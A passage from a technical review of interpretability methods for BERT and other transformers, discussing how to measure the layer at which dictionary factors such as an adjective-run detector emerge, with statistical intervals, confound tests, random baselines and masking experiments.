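$$I_c^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\alpha_{c,i}^{(\ell)}$$

They plotted this score by layer for each factor and used the curve to decide where the factor emerges. Factors that peaked early usually corresponded to word senses. Most of those that peaked after layer 6 corresponded to patterns over several words or longer passages.

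The score measures how strongly the model uses a direction, so it can stay the same when the contexts that activate the direction change. Suppose a factor's largest activations average 5 at both layer 4 and layer 8, but its strongest contexts change from single words of praise to runs of adjectives. The curve would be flat even though the pattern had appeared between those layers. The unit-conversion factor comes close to this case. Parts of the pattern, such as brackets and numbers, already activate it at layers 4 and 6, where none of its top 200 contexts is a conversion.

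The score can also rise while the contexts stay the same, because activations depend on the length of the hidden state. For example, if a hidden state points exactly along a factor of length 1, the BERT dictionary's penalty of 0.27 gives an activation of 0.73 when the hidden state has length 1 and 1.73 when it has length 2. BERT normalises its hidden states but then rescales them with learned weights that differ between layers, so their typical length can vary with depth. The score also depends on the size of the corpus, since the 1,000 largest activations in a billion words will usually be higher than those in a million. This doesn't distort a comparison of layers on the same text, but it makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

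Even if the curve measures a pattern's strength, it peaks at a different layer from the one where the pattern first appears. Yun and colleagues class factor 42, "something unfortunate happened", as mid-level, and they associate mid-level factors with peaks after layer 6. Yet 94 per cent of factor 42's top contexts already fit the label at layer 4.

The importance score is still worth plotting next to the share. At a layer where the unit is barely active, even its top 200 activations may be close to zero, and a high share among them is poor evidence that the layer represents the pattern. With sparse coding, a factor may have fewer than 200 non-zero activations at some layer, so the rest of the top 200 are zeros in arbitrary order.

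### What the 2021 study found for adjective runs

Yun and colleagues describe the adjective factor, number 35, in words. They see the first signs of the pattern at layer 4 and further progress at layer 6, and they call it "quite reliable" by layer 8. Their evidence is a figure showing the five strongest contexts at each of these layers. One context at layer 8, where the factor's activation is 9.5, describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They also altered this sentence to see which changes weakened the response, but only at layer 8, so the test doesn't show where the pattern begins.

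Factor 35 has no row in the table of percentages and no list in the appendix, which gives fifteen contexts each for a dozen other mid-level factors. The verbal description fits many different curves. For example, the shares at layers 4, 6 and 8 could be 20, 60 and 95 per cent, or 55, 80 and 95 per cent. If the pattern counts as present once its share passes 50 per cent, it begins at layer 6 in the first case and at layer 4 or earlier in the second.

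Looking at only the five strongest contexts can also make a unit seem more selective than it is. The unit may respond most strongly to textbook examples of its pattern and slightly less strongly to other things. At layer 8, for example, the top five contexts could all be adjective runs while the top 200 were a mixture.

### Ten patterns with published counts

For ten other factors, Yun and colleagues reported the percentage of the 200 strongest activations that showed the pattern at layers 4, 6, 8 and 10.

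| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 | Measurement with its conversion in brackets | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| 42 | Something unfortunate happened | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | Doing something again or making it new again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 86 | Consecutive years, as in the names of football seasons | 0 | 100 | 85 | 95.5 |
| 102 | African names | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
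| 125 | Paraphrase of someone introduced by name and career | 15.5 | 99 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 184 | Institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39 | 63 |
| 193 | Time span in years | 97 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| 195 | Run of nouns in a list | 8 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | Place in the United States, as "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91 | 77.5 |

The pattern most similar to a run of adjectives is a run of nouns. Typical contexts list animals ("foxes, weasels, ground squirrels, mice") or hobbies. At layer 4, only 16 of the noun factor's 200 strongest contexts are such lists, but at layer 6, the next layer measured, 197 are. The adjective factor may grow similarly, since both patterns are lists with commas, but Yun and colleagues describe its growth as more gradual, and the noun counts can't replace the missing adjective counts.

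A single word is enough to identify several of the patterns with high shares at layer 4. "Suffered" or "died" indicates an unfortunate event, "revamped" indicates making something new again, and an African name is recognisable on its own. Yun and colleagues classify these factors as mid-level, but detecting them may not require information from several tokens, except when a single word is split into pieces. Their early appearance is therefore weak evidence of when models begin to represent patterns that have to span several words.

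The last two patterns to appear, unit conversions and institutions with abbreviations, both use brackets to restate what comes before. To tell these patterns from other uses of brackets, the model has to recognise the relation between the two parts. This could explain why both appear late, but it is a guess from two cases.

### From shares to an onset layer

To turn a row of the table into a single number, one chooses a threshold $\tau$ and finds the first measured layer at which the share reaches it:

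$$L(\tau)=\min\{\ell:\ s^{(\ell)}\ge\tau\}$$

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the *onset layer* is layer 4 or earlier for five of the ten patterns: unfortunate events, doing something again, African names, time spans and places in the United States. Consecutive years, paraphrases and runs of nouns follow at layer 6, unit conversions at layer 8 (64.5 per cent), and institutions with abbreviations at layer 10 (63 per cent).

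The method gives no reason to prefer 50 per cent to other thresholds, so it makes sense to try several. The next table shows how many of the ten patterns have reached each threshold by each layer.

| Threshold | By layer 4 | By layer 6 | By layer 8 | By layer 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 75% | 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 90% | 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
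| 95% | 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Eight patterns reach the threshold by layer 6 at every threshold from 25 to 90 per cent, because most shares have jumped past all these values by then. The total by layer 4 varies more with the threshold. "Doing something again" reaches 74.5 per cent there, just short of a threshold of 75. The onset of institutions with abbreviations moves from layer 6 at a threshold of 10 per cent to layer 8 at 25 and layer 10 at 50, and the pattern's share never reaches 75. For a pattern that grows this slowly, the whole curve is more informative than any one onset layer.

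Unfortunate events, African names and time spans are already above 90 per cent at layer 4, the lowest layer in the table, so their onset should be recorded as "layer 4 or earlier". It could be as early as layer 1 or even the input embeddings. Raising the threshold helps little when the share starts at 99 per cent. An average onset that treated these patterns as starting at exactly layer 4 would be too high. The spacing of the measured layers also limits the precision of the other onsets. Runs of nouns have their onset at layer 6 in the table, but a count at layer 5 might already have passed the threshold.

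The definition also doesn't account for changes after the share first reaches the threshold. The share for consecutive years rises from 0 to 100 per cent at layer 6, drops to 85 at layer 8 and recovers to 95.5 at layer 10. For places in the United States, it falls from 91 per cent at layer 8 to 77.5 at layer 10. A stricter definition would require the share to stay above the threshold at all later measured layers. With a 90 per cent threshold, the onset of consecutive years would then move from layer 6 to layer 10, and places in the United States would have no onset. The running total would be 3, 6, 6 and 8 instead of 3, 8, 8 and 9.

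When the share falls, other contexts have entered the unit's top 200, but the model may still represent the pattern. For example, the factor for American places might respond to "city, state" as strongly at layer 10 as at layer 8, but also respond to a few other kinds of place. To check whether the pattern has been lost, one can take the contexts that showed it at layer 8 and measure the activations of the same tokens at layer 10.

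These totals don't estimate what proportion of BERT's multi-word patterns appear by layer 6. Yun and colleagues write that they had room for only a few factors, and they mention the risk of cherry-picking. They call the ten factors typical but don't explain how they chose them. A factor with no recognisable pattern at any layer is very unlikely to have been included in the table. Estimating the proportion would require drawing factors at random and also reporting those for which nobody could name a pattern.

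### Sampling error and repeated passages

The 200 strongest contexts are not a random sample of text. For one corpus they are simply the top of the ranking, and the share among them is exact, apart from labelling mistakes. Sampling error comes in when one asks what the share would be on another corpus of the same kind. A common way to express it is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $p$ among $n$ independent contexts, its ends are

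$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for a 95 per cent interval. The formula keeps both ends between 0 and 1, which matters here because many of the shares are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

For runs of nouns, the interval is about 5 to 13 per cent at layer 4 (16 of 200) and about 96 to 99.5 per cent at layer 6 (197 of 200). These intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the rise. For places in the United States at layer 4 (103 of 200), the interval is about 45 to 58 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent threshold, so on a different corpus the number of patterns present by layer 4 could easily be four instead of five.

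These intervals are too narrow because they treat each context as independent evidence, and the lists in the appendix contain many repeats. Among the fifteen contexts for African names at layer 10, four passages appear twice, shifted by a few words or cut off at a different point. Six of the fifteen mention a man called Mwanga and seem to come from one article about an album. Five passages appear twice among the fifteen contexts for doing something again, and one passage about a coin historian appears three times in the list for factor 125.

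Yun and colleagues write that a factor's 1,000 strongest activations correspond to 1,000 different sequences. The repeats could still arise if the sequences overlapped, or if the ranking counted neighbouring tokens, such as two pieces of one name, separately. Either way, a second copy of a passage adds almost no information about how the factor would behave on other text.

One can estimate the effect by asking how many independent contexts would carry the same information. If all the contexts from one article agree with each other, which is the worst case, and article $j$ supplies $m_j$ contexts, the effective number is

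$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j m_j\right)^2}{\sum_j m_j^2}$$

The fifteen contexts for African names appear, from their subjects, to come from about seven articles, which supply 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 of them. The effective number of independent contexts is then $225/53$, or about 4.2. If the same ratio held for the whole top 200, those would be equivalent to about 57 independent contexts.

The appendix has no list for runs of nouns, so the amount of repetition there is unknown. If the effective number of contexts were 57, the interval would widen to about 3 to 18 per cent at layer 4 and about 91 to 99.8 per cent at layer 6, and the jump between the layers would still be beyond doubt. Smaller changes would be less certain. For places in the United States, the drop from 91 to 77.5 per cent looks clear with 200 independent contexts, which give intervals of 86 to 94 and 71 to 83 per cent.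 With 57, the intervals widen to 81 to 96 and 65 to 86 per cent and overlap, so the drop could be partly an accident of which articles were in the corpus.

Repeated contexts from one article can shift the share as well as its interval. If one article supplies forty of the top 200 contexts, its style can move the share by up to 20 percentage points. The simplest remedy is to keep only the strongest activation from each article and continue down the ranking until there are 200 contexts from 200 articles. This list includes weaker activations than the original, so the researcher should use the same rule at every layer.

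Resampling whole articles gives a more realistic interval. The researcher draws articles at random, with replacement, until the new corpus has as many articles as the original, then ranks the activations again and recomputes the share. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Contexts from further down the ranking will sometimes enter the top 200, so the researcher has to label more than 200 at the outset, perhaps 400. Using the same draws for every layer also gives an interval for the difference between layers 4 and 6 that accounts for both layers having processed the same text.

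The uncertainty is much larger for the adjective factor. If all five contexts at layer 8 were runs of adjectives and they were a random sample, the Wilson interval would be 57 to 100 per cent. If an earlier layer had three runs out of five, its interval would be 23 to 88 per cent. These intervals overlap widely, and the top five contexts in a ranking are not a random sample. Yun and colleagues released their code and built a website for exploring the factors, so a researcher could fill in the missing row by labelling 200 contexts for factor 35 at each layer, each from a different article.

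## Checking that the unit responds to the pattern and not to topic or wording

The adjective factor at layer 8 might respond to something other than runs of adjectives, even if all 200 of its strongest contexts contained one. The contexts that Yun and colleagues display come mostly from reviews, where a run of adjectives usually appears with praise or scorn, quotation marks, commas and words like "album" or "film". A unit that responded to critics' prose in general would also have many adjective runs among its strongest contexts, because critics use them so often. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to change one property of the text and keep the others fixed.

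### One album review in several versions

Yun and colleagues ran this check at layer 8. They took the album review quoted earlier ("full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs"), rewrote it in five ways, and recorded the factor's activation at one marked word in each version. They also tested a book review they wrote themselves and an unrelated sentence.

| Text | Activation |
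|---|---:|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives ("delightful, lively, exciting, interesting") | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives ("unfortunate, heartbroken, annoying, boring") | 8.2 |
| Invented book review ("innovative, beautiful and brilliant") | 7.9 |
| Fewer adjectives ("thrilling and sometimes downright silly") | 7.8 |
| Neutral words ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives replaced by the token for unknown words | 5.3 |
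| Unrelated sentence about balloons in a game | 0.0 |

The factor doesn't depend on particular adjectives or on praise. Swapping in four new adjectives lowers its activation by only 0.3, and using negative ones lowers it by only 1.3. Yun and colleagues conclude that the factor activates more strongly the closer a text comes to the pattern.

The neutral version doesn't fit this conclusion well. Its list is full length, yet the activation falls by 3.3, about twice the 1.7 drop from cutting the list to two adjectives. A factor that detected any run of adjectives should respond at least as strongly to a long neutral list as to a short evaluative one, so this one may partly track critics' evaluative language.

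That number comes from one sentence per condition, and the neutral sentence differs from the original in more than tone. "Rock" is usually a noun, and both "rock" and "electronic" name kinds of music, so BERT may represent the words as a list of genres. Other neutral adjectives could have given a quite different number.

All five rewritten versions keep the album, the words "full of" and the ending "sometimes downright silly songs". Yun and colleagues describe one version as masking every adjective, but it still contains "thrilling" and "silly", so its activation of 5.3 isn't the activation for a review without adjectives. The book review changes the subject but is again praise in quotation marks. The unrelated sentence isn't a review and has neither the adjectives nor the list. Yun and colleagues chose it as a sentence with a quotation mark, though the printed text has none. Separating the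 explanations would require a run of adjectives outside a review and a review without such a run, and the test includes neither.

### Crossing the run with tone and genre

A fuller test would combine the number of adjectives with tone and genre in every possible way. Here is a small version:

| Genre | Tone | One adjective | Three adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Evaluative | The critic called the show lively. | The critic called the show zany, lively and uninhibited. |
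| Review | Neutral | The critic called the show bilingual. | The critic called the show short, bilingual and unscripted. |
| Inventory | Evaluative | The clerk recorded the chair as elegant. | The clerk recorded the chair as sturdy, elegant and charming. |
| Inventory | Neutral | The clerk recorded the chair as wooden. | The clerk recorded the chair as brown, wooden and foldable. |

In each row, the researcher measures the activation at the adjective that both sentences share, such as "lively", and averages over many sentences of the same kind. The effect of the run at layer $\ell$, for genre $g$ and tone $t$, is

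$$R^{(\ell)}_{g,t}=\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{g,t}(\text{three})-\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{g,t}(\text{one})$$

The subtraction removes most of what the shared word contributes by itself. For a unit that detects adjective runs of any kind, $R$ should be clearly positive and about the same size in all four rows. A unit that detects critics' prose would be active in both columns of the review rows, with $R$ close to zero. If $R$ is large only in the evaluative rows, the unit detects lists of judgements, which is still a multi-word pattern, but a narrower one than its label suggests. The published activations for factor 35 are compatible with this last possibility.

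This test can also correct the estimate of where the pattern begins. In an invented example using the evaluative reviews, the average activation at layer 4 is 3.0 for one adjective and 3.2 for three, and at layer 8 it is 4.0 for one and 8.5 for three. The run effect therefore grows from 0.2 to 4.5. The number of runs among the strongest contexts at layer 4 might already be high, because words of praise in reviews often appear in lists. But the unit hardly distinguishes a list from a single word of praise at that layer, since the run effect is only 0.2.

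Activations at different layers aren't on the same scale, so a researcher should divide $R$ by the standard deviation of the activations at that layer before drawing the curve. It also helps to report the two averages next to $R$, because with sparse coding a factor can be exactly zero for both sentences. $R$ is then zero because the factor is inactive, not because it is active but unaffected by the run.

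The crossed design still leaves several confounds, because a list of three adjectives also adds commas, a conjunction and length to the sentence. A list of nouns with the same punctuation, such as "The critic reviewed plays, films and albums", shows how much the punctuation contributes. A sentence that spreads the adjectives out, such as "The lively show had a zany host and an uninhibited crowd", tests whether they have to stand together. If "lively" activates the unit as strongly here as in the list, the unit responds to several nearby adjectives and not to a sequence. Stacked adjectives, as in "a big red ball", would show whether the unit also responds without commas.

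Testing every length from one to five adjectives also helps, because the activation of a unit that detects the pattern should jump between one adjective and two and then level off, while that of a unit that adds up evaluative words should keep rising. With forty sentence frames, five lengths, three tones and two genres, the test needs 1,200 sentences, which BERT can process quickly. The frames are independent of each other but sentences from the same frame are not, so confidence intervals should come from resampling frames rather than single sentences.

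### Runs that the unit misses

Constructed sentences can show what activates a unit, but not how accurately it detects the pattern in ordinary text. The standard measures of this are *precision*, the proportion of the unit's activations that fall on the pattern, and *recall*, the proportion of the pattern's instances that activate the unit. The contexts that activate the unit most strongly can reveal only false positives, because they never include an instance that the unit missed.

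Yun and colleagues tested whether one factor responds specifically to "left" as a verb. Using the Brown corpus, in which annotators had marked each word's part of speech, they compared the factor's activation on "left" as a verb with its activation on all other uses of the word. At layer 0, the two averages were the same. At layer 2, the average was higher for the verbs, and by layer 4 a single cut-off separated the two groups almost completely.

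The classifier mentioned earlier, which slightly outscored a BERT model with extra training in part-of-speech tagging, applies such a cut-off. Its F1 score combines a precision $P$ of 97.2 per cent and a recall $R$ of 95.8 per cent:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times 97.2\times 95.8}{97.2+95.8}\approx 96.5$$

The BERT model had slightly higher precision (97.5) and slightly lower recall (95.2). An older tagger based on a perceptron, a simple kind of classifier, scored 94.1. The comparison slightly favours the factor, because its cut-off was fitted to one word while a tagger has to handle every word. The test does show that the factor covers nearly all uses of "left" as a verb. It also follows the same occurrences of the word through the layers, unlike the lists of strongest contexts.

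A similar test for adjective runs would be easy to set up, because the Brown corpus marks adjectives. A program could find every run of two or more, and a researcher could record how often factor 35 passes a fixed threshold on them. The results could also be split by genre. If the factor were active on 90 per cent of the runs in reviews and 20 per cent of those elsewhere, "critics' adjectives" would be a better name for it. For the recall to be meaningful, the threshold has to be set on separate text, and it should be high enough that the factor rarely passes it on single adjectives.

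Many patterns have no annotated corpus, but a language model can write new examples, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had one do in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave the model fifteen short passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and recorded the fraction that also activated the feature. They tested 2,061 features of a very large SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with the most interpretable examples, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

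The language model could have caused these failures by writing bad examples, so Tian and colleagues had people compare its passages with the originals without telling them where each came from. The judges rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine activating passages. The failures therefore seem to be real gaps in the features.

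Six per cent is a small share of interpretable features, but the rate could be higher for patterns over several words. Tian and colleagues kept only features that appeared often enough and still worked when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side. These criteria excluded nearly 80 per cent of the features they had sampled and, they note, may favour simple ones. They also describe a known cause of such gaps, *feature absorption*, in which a general feature is inactive because a more specific one is active instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra. Similarly, a general unit for adjective runs could be inactive on lists of praise if the dictionary had a separate unit for those.

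The method has a particular weakness when applied to the adjective factor. The language model imitates the examples it receives, so if these are all reviews, the new passages will be reviews too. A unit that responded only to critics' adjectives would then get a perfect score. Generated examples can show that a unit misses some texts similar to the passages that activate it most strongly, but testing whether it detects the pattern in other genres requires text from those genres.

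### The same direction on other texts

The "interpretability illusion" mentioned in the background section is the best-known evidence that a single corpus can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each direction they studied, they looked at the ten sentences from one source that activated it most strongly.

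Neuron 221 illustrates the problem, because the sentences that activated it most strongly had something different in common in each dataset. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events, and in the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw of sentences. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the 25 neurons, 82 per cent of the 33 random directions and 14 per cent of the 29 random sets. Neurons averaged about 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

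The result for random directions is the most damaging. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything, yet its top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way BERT clusters similar sentences, since the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same few clusters. Each source also occupies its own region of the space, so a different source supplies different clusters. Unusual sentences contribute too. In the Quora data, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the others made up 48 per cent of all top-ten entries, but the illusion persisted when the experimenters removed them.

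The figures of 80 per cent and 2.5 patterns don't transfer to the adjective factor, factor 35. Bolukbasi and colleagues used one vector per sentence, taken from a special marker at the start of the text in the final layer, and their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in this vector. Factor 35 is a learned direction that Yun and colleagues measured on single words at several layers. Its activation also depends on competition with the other factors in the dictionary, unlike that of a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a lower standard of evidence. They required only three matching sentences out of ten, while many of the factors with published counts show their pattern in more than 95 per cent of 200 contexts.

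Relying on one kind of text is a problem here too. All the contexts that Yun and colleagues print read like Wikipedia, and passages about the reception of albums and films could form their own cluster among the hidden states of words, just as they might among sentence vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7, believed the illusion occurs there too, and called for repeating the work on single tokens and earlier layers. The obvious check for factor 35 is to keep the dictionary fixed and rank the factor's activations again on novels, forum posts and product descriptions, using the same written rule for what counts as a run of adjectives.

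### Random baselines

Random directions make a useful baseline for a count as well. A researcher can draw directions at random, rank the hidden states along each one, and apply the rule for adjective runs to the top 200 contexts. If someone found factor 35 by searching a dictionary of 2,000 factors for interesting ones, its count should be compared with the highest count among 2,000 random directions, because the average would be too low a baseline. That is too many contexts to label by hand, but a part-of-speech tagger could count the runs, and people could check a sample.

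*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two related baselines for SAEs. One replaces the trained directions with random ones, and the other shuffles the written descriptions so that each feature is scored on another feature's description. For adjective runs, the equivalent of shuffling is to apply the rule to the strongest contexts of other factors, preferably ones that are active on similar text. Factor 99, the "past tense" factor, is a good candidate because its contexts also mostly concern songs, games and books. Only one of its fifteen contexts in the appendix contains a list of adjectives ("fourth and final single"). In this small sample, text on these subjects rarely contains adjective lists, which is some evidence that factor 35 doesn't simply detect the topic.

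A third baseline keeps the same text but randomises the model's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia decoder models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which tokens activate the feature. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well on this test as those from the trained models.

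This is likely because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for single words. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input vector with new random noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell to about chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, so the problem may be less severe in BERT, which is closer in size to Pythia-70M than to the largest model they tested.

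Their most relevant result for multi-word patterns concerns how many different words activate a feature. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word $v$ among its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

A unit that is active only on "entertaining" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over 64 adjectives has an entropy of 6 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random copies, as one would expect of features tied to one word or a few. Training therefore produces the move away from single words in higher layers. However, high entropy alone does not show that a unit detects a pattern, because the version with noisy inputs had the highest entropy of all.

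For the adjective factor, a BERT with random weights would give a baseline for the top-activation share. That model might well have a unit that responds to the word "entertaining". If 30 per cent of the occurrences of "entertaining" are in lists, the unit's share for adjective runs would be around 30 per cent at every layer, even though nothing in the model detects lists. The trained model's share, and its rise from layer to layer, are evidence of learned patterns only to the extent that they exceed those of the random model.

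### Inserting words

Researchers can also test for single-word triggers directly, by putting a unit's favourite tokens into text where the pattern is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this with SAE features that seemed to detect reasoning. They first chose, for each combination of model, layer and dataset, the 100 features whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. For each feature they then found the tokens that activated it most and inserted about three of them into 64-token passages of web text. They measured the change as

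$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{injected}}-\bar a_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. A value of 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one.

In the fourteen main combinations, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features showed at least a small effect, and between 23 and 66 per cent showed a large one. In two additional tests with Gemma 2 models, 43 per cent showed at least a small effect. So a feature can separate two kinds of text very well because it responds to a word like "wait" that is more common in one of them.

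Ma and colleagues then gave the features that passed this test a harder one. They used a language model to propose what each feature might be detecting and to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature anyway, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should leave it inactive. None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, so it is hard to know how often a genuine one would pass. The result also concerns reasoning, which people can express in far more ways than a list of adjectives. A unit for a grammatical pattern is more likely to stay active when the text is paraphrased, provided that the paraphrase keeps the list.

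Token injection needs an adjustment for patterns that consist of words. The tokens that activate factor 35 most strongly are probably adjectives, and three of them side by side at the start of a passage already form a run. If the factor responded, it would be correctly detecting the pattern, but the test would class it as driven by tokens. This matters because inserting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70 per cent of the features in the one combination that Ma and colleagues broke down by method. For adjective runs, comparing the same three adjectives scattered through the passage and placed together is more informative. A response to the scattered words shows that single adjectives are enough to activate the factor, and any further rise when they are together is due to the run.

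### Masking words

The opposite approach starts from a context that activates the unit and hides parts of it. Yun and colleagues did this with LIME, a general method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. Unlike ablation, it changes only the text and leaves the inside of the model alone. A program makes many copies of the context and replaces random tokens in each with the token for unknown words. It then fits the unit's activation $f$ on each copy $s'$ with a linear formula:

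$$f(s')\approx w_0+\sum_t w_t m_t$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the copy keeps token $t$ and 0 if not. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and penalises large values of $w_t$. In a second round, the program masks only the tokens with the largest weights from the first. The final weights form a *saliency map*, usually shown as colours over the text.

Yun and colleagues used these maps for patterns that span a whole passage and published none for the adjective factor. Such a map would be a quick way to look for confounds. Large weights on the neighbouring adjectives and commas would support the label, while large weights on "album", "critic" or the quotation marks would point to the topic. A map can't show that the unit needs several words together, however. Imagine a unit whose activation at "lively" is 1 if both neighbouring adjectives are present and 0 otherwise, and another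 unit for which either neighbour is enough. If each neighbour is masked half the time, and all copies count equally with no penalty, the best linear fits are

$$f_{\text{both}}\approx -0.25+0.5\,m_1+0.5\,m_2,\qquad f_{\text{either}}\approx 0.25+0.5\,m_1+0.5\,m_2$$

The two maps look the same because their weights are identical. The biography factor has the same problem. Yun and colleagues found high weights on the birth date, names, relatives and career, and concluded that the model combines these details to detect the opening of a biography. The map would look much the same if each detail activated the factor separately.

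To tell the two cases apart, one needs only the four combinations of keeping and masking the two neighbours. Writing $f_{11}$ for the activation with both kept and $f_{10}$, $f_{01}$ and $f_{00}$ for the others, the interaction

$$f_{11}-f_{10}-f_{01}+f_{00}$$

is 1 for the unit that needs both neighbours and −1 for the unit that needs only one. A positive interaction is direct evidence that a unit responds to a combination.

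Replacing words with the unknown-word token can also distort the result. In the altered album reviews, deleting three of the adjectives gave an activation of 7.8, but replacing three with this token gave 5.3, even though "thrilling" and "silly" remained in both versions. The token, or the commas left around it, seems to lower the activation more than losing the words does. Deleting tokens, as researchers have done in tests of feed-forward neurons, avoids this but shifts the position of every later word. Replacing an adjective with an ordinary word of another kind, such as a noun, is often safer, and it makes sense to try more than one replacement.

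### A sequence of checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work. A unit that fails one of them may still detect a real but narrower pattern, and the count by layer then has to be repeated for that pattern. For the adjective factor, the only published evidence of this kind is the set of altered sentences at layer 8, which covers a small part of the sixth check.

1. Apply the rule for the pattern to random contexts and to the strongest contexts of other units on similar text. The sign of failure is a share close to the unit's own.
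2. Rank the unit's activations again on a corpus from another genre that contains many instances of the pattern. The unit fails if its strongest contexts there have something else in common.
3. Repeat the count for random directions and for a model with random weights. It is a failure if the best random direction reaches a similar share, or if the random model's shares rise with depth in the same way.
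4. Mask the tokens in some of the strongest contexts, singly and in pairs. Large weights on topic words or quotation marks are a bad sign, and so is an interaction of zero or less between members of the run.
5. Insert the unit's strongest words into unrelated text, first scattered and then together. If the scattered words activate the unit just as much, it detects words and not their sequence.
6. Measure the run effect at every layer in sentences that cross length, tone and genre. An effect that appears only in reviews or only with evaluative adjectives means that the label is too broad.
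7. Measure recall on text in which every instance is marked. The unit fails as a general detector if it misses most instances, or most of those outside the genre where its strongest contexts come from.

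## Repeating the measurement in other models

Yun and colleagues found word senses in BERT's lower layers and most multi-word patterns from about the middle layers upwards, but their counts come from one model, one dictionary and one group of annotators. If the same order appears with other models, units and annotators, it is less likely to be an accident of BERT or of how Yun and colleagues read its contexts. Researchers have made comparable measurements in decoders, using feed-forward neurons, probes and SAE features. None of these studies was designed to track runs of adjectives, so none replicates the result for factor 35, but they are relevant to the wider claim that patterns with a longer span or more abstract content appear in higher layers.

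### Feed-forward neurons in a 16-layer decoder

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) contains the oldest of these measurements, which predates the BERT study. It treats each feed-forward neuron as an entry in a memory. A neuron's key is the set of weights it applies to the hidden state, and its value is the vector it adds to the output. Its activation therefore measures how well the text so far matches its key.

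Their model was a 16-layer decoder with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They chose ten neurons per layer at random, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed the activation at the end of every prefix of every training sentence ("I love dogs" has three prefixes, "I", "I love" and "I love dogs"). Graduate students in language processing then read each neuron's 25 prefixes with the highest activations, described every pattern that occurred in at least three of those prefixes, and classed it as shallow (such as a recurring phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

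The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and at least one for every neuron. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes showed a pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often ended in the same word, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Geva and colleagues sampled at random, so their results describe the layers as a whole, unlike the results for the ten hand-picked factors in BERT.

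The paper prints all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5. Twenty-one end in "press", whether the word means pushing a button, the newspapers or a wrestling move. Another ends in "news" and fits only a second pattern, texts about the press. Of the three that fit neither pattern, two end in "switched", one fewer than the three prefixes a pattern requires. This neuron responds to a word's form largely regardless of its meaning, although other neurons in the same layer may well distinguish between meanings.

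Geva and colleagues counted a pattern if it appeared in just three of 25 prefixes. Bolukbasi and colleagues required three sentences out of ten and still found patterns for 82 per cent of random directions in BERT. Geva and colleagues had no such baseline, and only one student labelled each neuron, so their finding that every neuron has a pattern is weak evidence. The shift from shallow to semantic patterns is better evidence, because the rule was equally lenient at every layer. It would be weaker if the students knew which layer they were labelling, and the paper doesn't mention hiding this from them.

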